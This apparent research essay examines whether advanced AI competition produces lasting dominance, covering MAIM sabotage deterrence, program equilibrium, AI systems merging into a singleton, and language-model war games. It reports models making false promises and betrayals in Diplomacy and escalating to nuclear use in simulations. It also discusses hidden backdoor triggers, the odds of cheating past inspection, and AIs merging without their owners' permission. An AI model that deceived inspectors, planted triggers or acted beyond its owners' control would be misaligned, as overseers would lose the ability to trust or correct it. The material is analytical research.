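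AI systems could be harder to satisfy than states. An AI that always had a use for more resources would want to change any rule that limited its share, which would make it a permanently dissatisfied power. An AI with a modest goal might be content with the existing rules, as the United States was with Britain's trading order.

Competition would favour the AI that reinvested more of its income. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows at 10% a year, while the other spends some of its income on the people it serves and grows at 9%. After a century the first has 71% of their combined resources, and after five centuries it has 99%.

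*AGI and Lock-in* lists evolution towards maximum reproduction as one possible future for intelligent life, but it also describes conditions that would weaken the selection pressure towards it. If AI systems can pursue intermediate aims equally well whatever their final goals, a benevolent AI could expand as fast as a selfish one and help people later, though people alive in the meantime would go without that help.

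Selection of this kind produces a lasting winner rather than a cycle. A cycle would also require something to slow down whichever system is ahead. Hanson's software rot or attacks by rivals might do that.

### Sabotaging the leader

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would openly bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

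A state might begin its sabotage with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres with missiles only as a last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, name fully autonomous AI research as the activity that would most clearly justify an attack. They hope the threat of attack will deter states for some years, until they can set up a system with reliable verification.

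The reasoning resembles power transition theory, except that the rising power is already the leader. The followers must act while they still can, because the leader can't credibly promise not to use its future strength against them. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

If MAIM worked, nobody would take over the world or overtake a rival by building superintelligence first. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it would lock in the current balance of power. Dominance would then neither recur nor accumulate, though this might last only as long as the threat of sabotage did.

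They also say this would happen only if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others, a rival preferred the risk of war to being dominated, and the leader preferred slowing down to fighting. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review by Delaney, gives its own first premise about a 70% chance of being true, depending on how well China understands what AI could do. If three such premises each had a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance that all three were true would be only about a third.

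### Would the threat work?

Some critics doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the operation under real conditions. He also does not expect a perfect defence against nuclear attack. If he is right, even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

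If Fearon is right, a takeover is less likely, but a preventive attack remains a danger. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still strike.

A government might also fail to see the threat in time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. The paper calls it hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act, and that a developer could hide its data centres or spread the work across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and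 cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' AI projects and prepare to disrupt them.

The two sides also disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, examines the conditions such deterrence would need. Hendrycks and Khoja report his objection that autonomous AI research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. They say most projections put the time needed to reach it at months to years.

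Sabotage may not be damaging enough to deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend resources on protection and push it towards less alarming research methods. This is reasonable, but it means that MAIM might only slow the race.

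Retaliation is a more serious problem for MAIM. In 2018 the United States announced that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think this could deter China from sabotaging an American project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy as evidence that vague threats can work, since no rival has tested exactly how large an attack would provoke a nuclear response. They also stress that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, not on retaliating afterwards. But the saboteur still has to worry about retaliation, so a nuclear threat that deterred cyberattacks would weaken MAIM.

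The standoff could also become more dangerous over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says it would be stable only if each side could see the other's project well enough and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. States would then have to choose between letting a rival finish its project and starting a war.

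### How two models treat the fear of disaster

Nuclear deterrence gets stronger as war gets more destructive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why this may not carry over to an AI race. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of the prize exceeds V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of attacking. If π is 50% and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than 102 when D is 100, and more than 202 when D is 200.

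In the modeled AI race, each state expects the other to build superintelligence anyway, and an uncontrolled AI would harm everyone, whoever built it. Waiting therefore does not reduce the chance of disaster, so states race however severe the disaster would be.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each weigh the expected harm from losing control of a superintelligence against the gains from racing. If the expected harm is great enough, a state will pause even if its rival continues, which can stop the race. Over a range below that level, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other would cheat. The temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when the two are closely matched, so parity plays much the same role as in Organski's theory.

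The models seem to differ mainly on whether one state's pause makes disaster less likely. If two developers each had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 19% if both built and 10% if one paused. If only the first system to arrive mattered, and both developers were equally careless, the risk would be 10% either way.

Some strategists would rather reduce the fear that drives the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing rivals that it would not trample them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines mutual restraint with assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), concentrate on making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient. Resilience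 doesn't depend on trust, but it makes a project harder to sabotage, a concern raised in *Against racing to AGI*. Restraint still faces the commitment problem, because a government can change its policy once it has the advantage.

### Agreements between AI systems

An AI may be able to make promises that a government can't, because others could in principle read the program that will carry them out. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a simple case in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Two programs play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's code before it moves. Each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

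One program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and betrays it otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player can gain by switching to another program, because the other player's copy would then betray it. The method is fragile, since one extra comma in either copy would end the cooperation. "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" (2014), by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will, even if its code is different.

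Two AI systems could build a joint successor that serves both their goals. Suppose the stronger one has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources. On average, war would then give the stronger AI 48% of the present resources and the weaker one 32%. Both would do better with a successor that devoted 60% of resources to the stronger AI's goal and 40% to the weaker one's. If one AI cared mostly about Earth and the other about distant space, each could get nearly everything it wanted.

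The shares would stay fixed even if one of the original AIs would otherwise have grown much stronger. In the earlier example of the disputed territory, the successor could therefore carry out next year's transfer, which the rising rival could not credibly promise to do. If every powerful actor joined, they would create a singleton by agreement. This would fit the accumulation view better than the recurrence view, although no leader would have defeated the others.

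### Can inspection be trusted?

All this depends on each side knowing what the other's AI will do. Current AI systems are neural networks with billions of numerical parameters, and a side cannot predict how such a system will behave by reading its parameters, as it could by reading one of Tennenholtz's short programs.

Deliberate deception makes inspection harder still. In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a developer could hide a trigger that changes a model's output. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, nobody could feasibly find the trigger just by testing the model. For some simple types of network, even full access to the parameters would not help. More testing therefore won't always expose a trick, though the result doesn't show that every AI could hide its intentions.

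Inspection would need to be very reliable to deter cheating. Suppose a fair merger gives each AI half of the world, a hidden trigger would give one of them everything, and getting caught leads to a war that leaves the cheat with an expected 40%. Cheating then gives the higher expected share unless inspectors catch more than 83% of attempts. If getting caught left the cheat with 10%, inspectors would need to catch only about 56%. Severe penalties can therefore make up for imperfect inspection, but they also make false alarms more dangerous. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest AI in 5% of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year would be 46%.

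Both sides could avoid some of these problems by building the successor together, so that neither had to trust a system the other had built. Each could check the training data, code and chips at every stage. But even a perfectly honest successor would offer little protection if one side kept a second AI in a hidden data centre, so inspectors would also have to account for most of the world's advanced chips.

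Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is unusually ill-suited to inspection. Civilian and military AI often work the same way, so an inspector who saw enough to tell them apart would also see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets.

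*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* is more optimistic, arguing that objective technical tests could confirm that a rival was keeping an agreement without exposing how its systems worked, and that AI would be very good at monitoring. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise favour AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods for checking where chips are. These tools could probably verify simple limits, such as a cap on the computing power in use, long before they could verify a powerful AI's goals. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* doubts that states can observe one another's progress well enough even for MAIM, and a merger would require them to observe much more.

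### The other obstacles to a merger

Even with perfect inspection, the two sides would still have to agree on their shares. Each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength, and opening its systems to prove that strength might reveal weaknesses the other could exploit. They could reveal or hand over their systems 1% at a time, so that neither would gain much by betraying the other at any stage. This would fail if a small transfer near the middle decided who would win a war.

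Some goals conflict so directly that no division of resources would satisfy both AIs, as when one wants to enforce a worldwide ban and the other wants to abolish it everywhere. They might agree to apply the ban in half the world or to draw lots, but an AI that found any violation intolerable might prefer to fight.

The AI systems would also need the authority to agree to a merger. A government that relied on an AI would be very unlikely to let it merge with a foreign one without political approval, so human distrust would again affect the negotiations. If the AIs could merge without permission, their owners would already have lost control of them.

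If two of three AI powers began building a successor together, the third might attack before they finished, for the same reason that followers might attack a leader under MAIM. Letting the third power join would remove that motive, but it could demand a large share in return for staying peaceful.

A stable division would require less trust than a merger. The parties would only need to see attack as worse for them than peace, as nuclear powers do now. Distance might make this easier in space, where a defender could have years to prepare for an attack from another star. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of many independent groups settling space in different directions until coordination among them becomes permanently impossible, which would lock in the division and prevent any leader from uniting them.

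### Language models in war games

Experiments with current AI show whether it tends to behave like a rising power, a balancer or a subject. An early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024), put copies of one model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and repeated each set-up ten times. All five models escalated to some degree, often by building up arms, and nuclear attacks occurred in a few runs. The study did not track which country led.

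*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tests power transition theory more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 games, some of which paired a rising power with a declining one. Aggressors escalated faster in these power transition games, and in every one the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. The declining powers said they had to resist to protect their global credibility.

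Much of this apparently strong support for Organski came from the instructions. The study counted reasoning that "this opportunity may not come again" as one of the signs, but the model playing the rising power noted that the scenario explicitly said so. The other side described itself as "the declining hegemon". A better test would give the models only each side's growth figures and see whether they worked out the danger themselves.

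The board game Diplomacy gives better evidence of balancing, because seven players negotiate privately and none starts with a large advantage. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every ran 15 games among leading models, and OpenAI's o3 was the most successful. In one game Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to winning, and o3 organised a coalition to stop it. Claude Opus 4 abandoned its alliance with Gemini after o3 promised a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. Then o3 betrayed Claude and won. The lead changed hands and the weaker players combined against the leader, but stopping Gemini helped another player win.

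*Civilization* is a longer contest and includes economic growth. In *Vox Deorum*, John Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 2,327 full games of *Civilization V* in which a language model chose the strategy and conventional software carried it out. The two models were competitive with the game's improved built-in AI, and each had its own style of play. The results don't show whether the other players balanced against whoever was ahead.

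In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Gordon Dai and colleagues, all the agents eventually submitted to a single ruler. They needed food and land, which they could get by farming, trading or robbing one another, and at first they robbed one another often. An agent could also accept a stronger one's authority in return for protection. The outcome matches Thomas Hobbes's argument that people would accept an absolute ruler to escape constant violence.

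The rules of these games explain much of what happened in them. Dai and colleagues designed their game to let players submit to one another. A Diplomacy player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres, so the game has an absorbing state by design. Diplomacy players also get stronger only by taking territory, so none can overtake a rival peacefully, as the United States overtook Britain.

The models' training data also almost certainly included Hobbes, accounts of the Cold War and advice on how to win at Diplomacy, so they may have reproduced familiar stories instead of reasoning from their own interests. They had no resources or future to protect. A model that launches a nuclear weapon because it is playing an aggressive president may behave quite differently when it controls something real.

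None of these experiments let the players inspect one another's code or build a joint successor, so they don't test the main argument against recurrence. Researchers could run the same contest hundreds of times with different growth rates and no references to hegemons, allowing inspection in half of the runs. If preventive attacks were much rarer in the runs with inspection, and stayed rare when some players could plant hidden triggers, the case for agreement would be considerably stronger.
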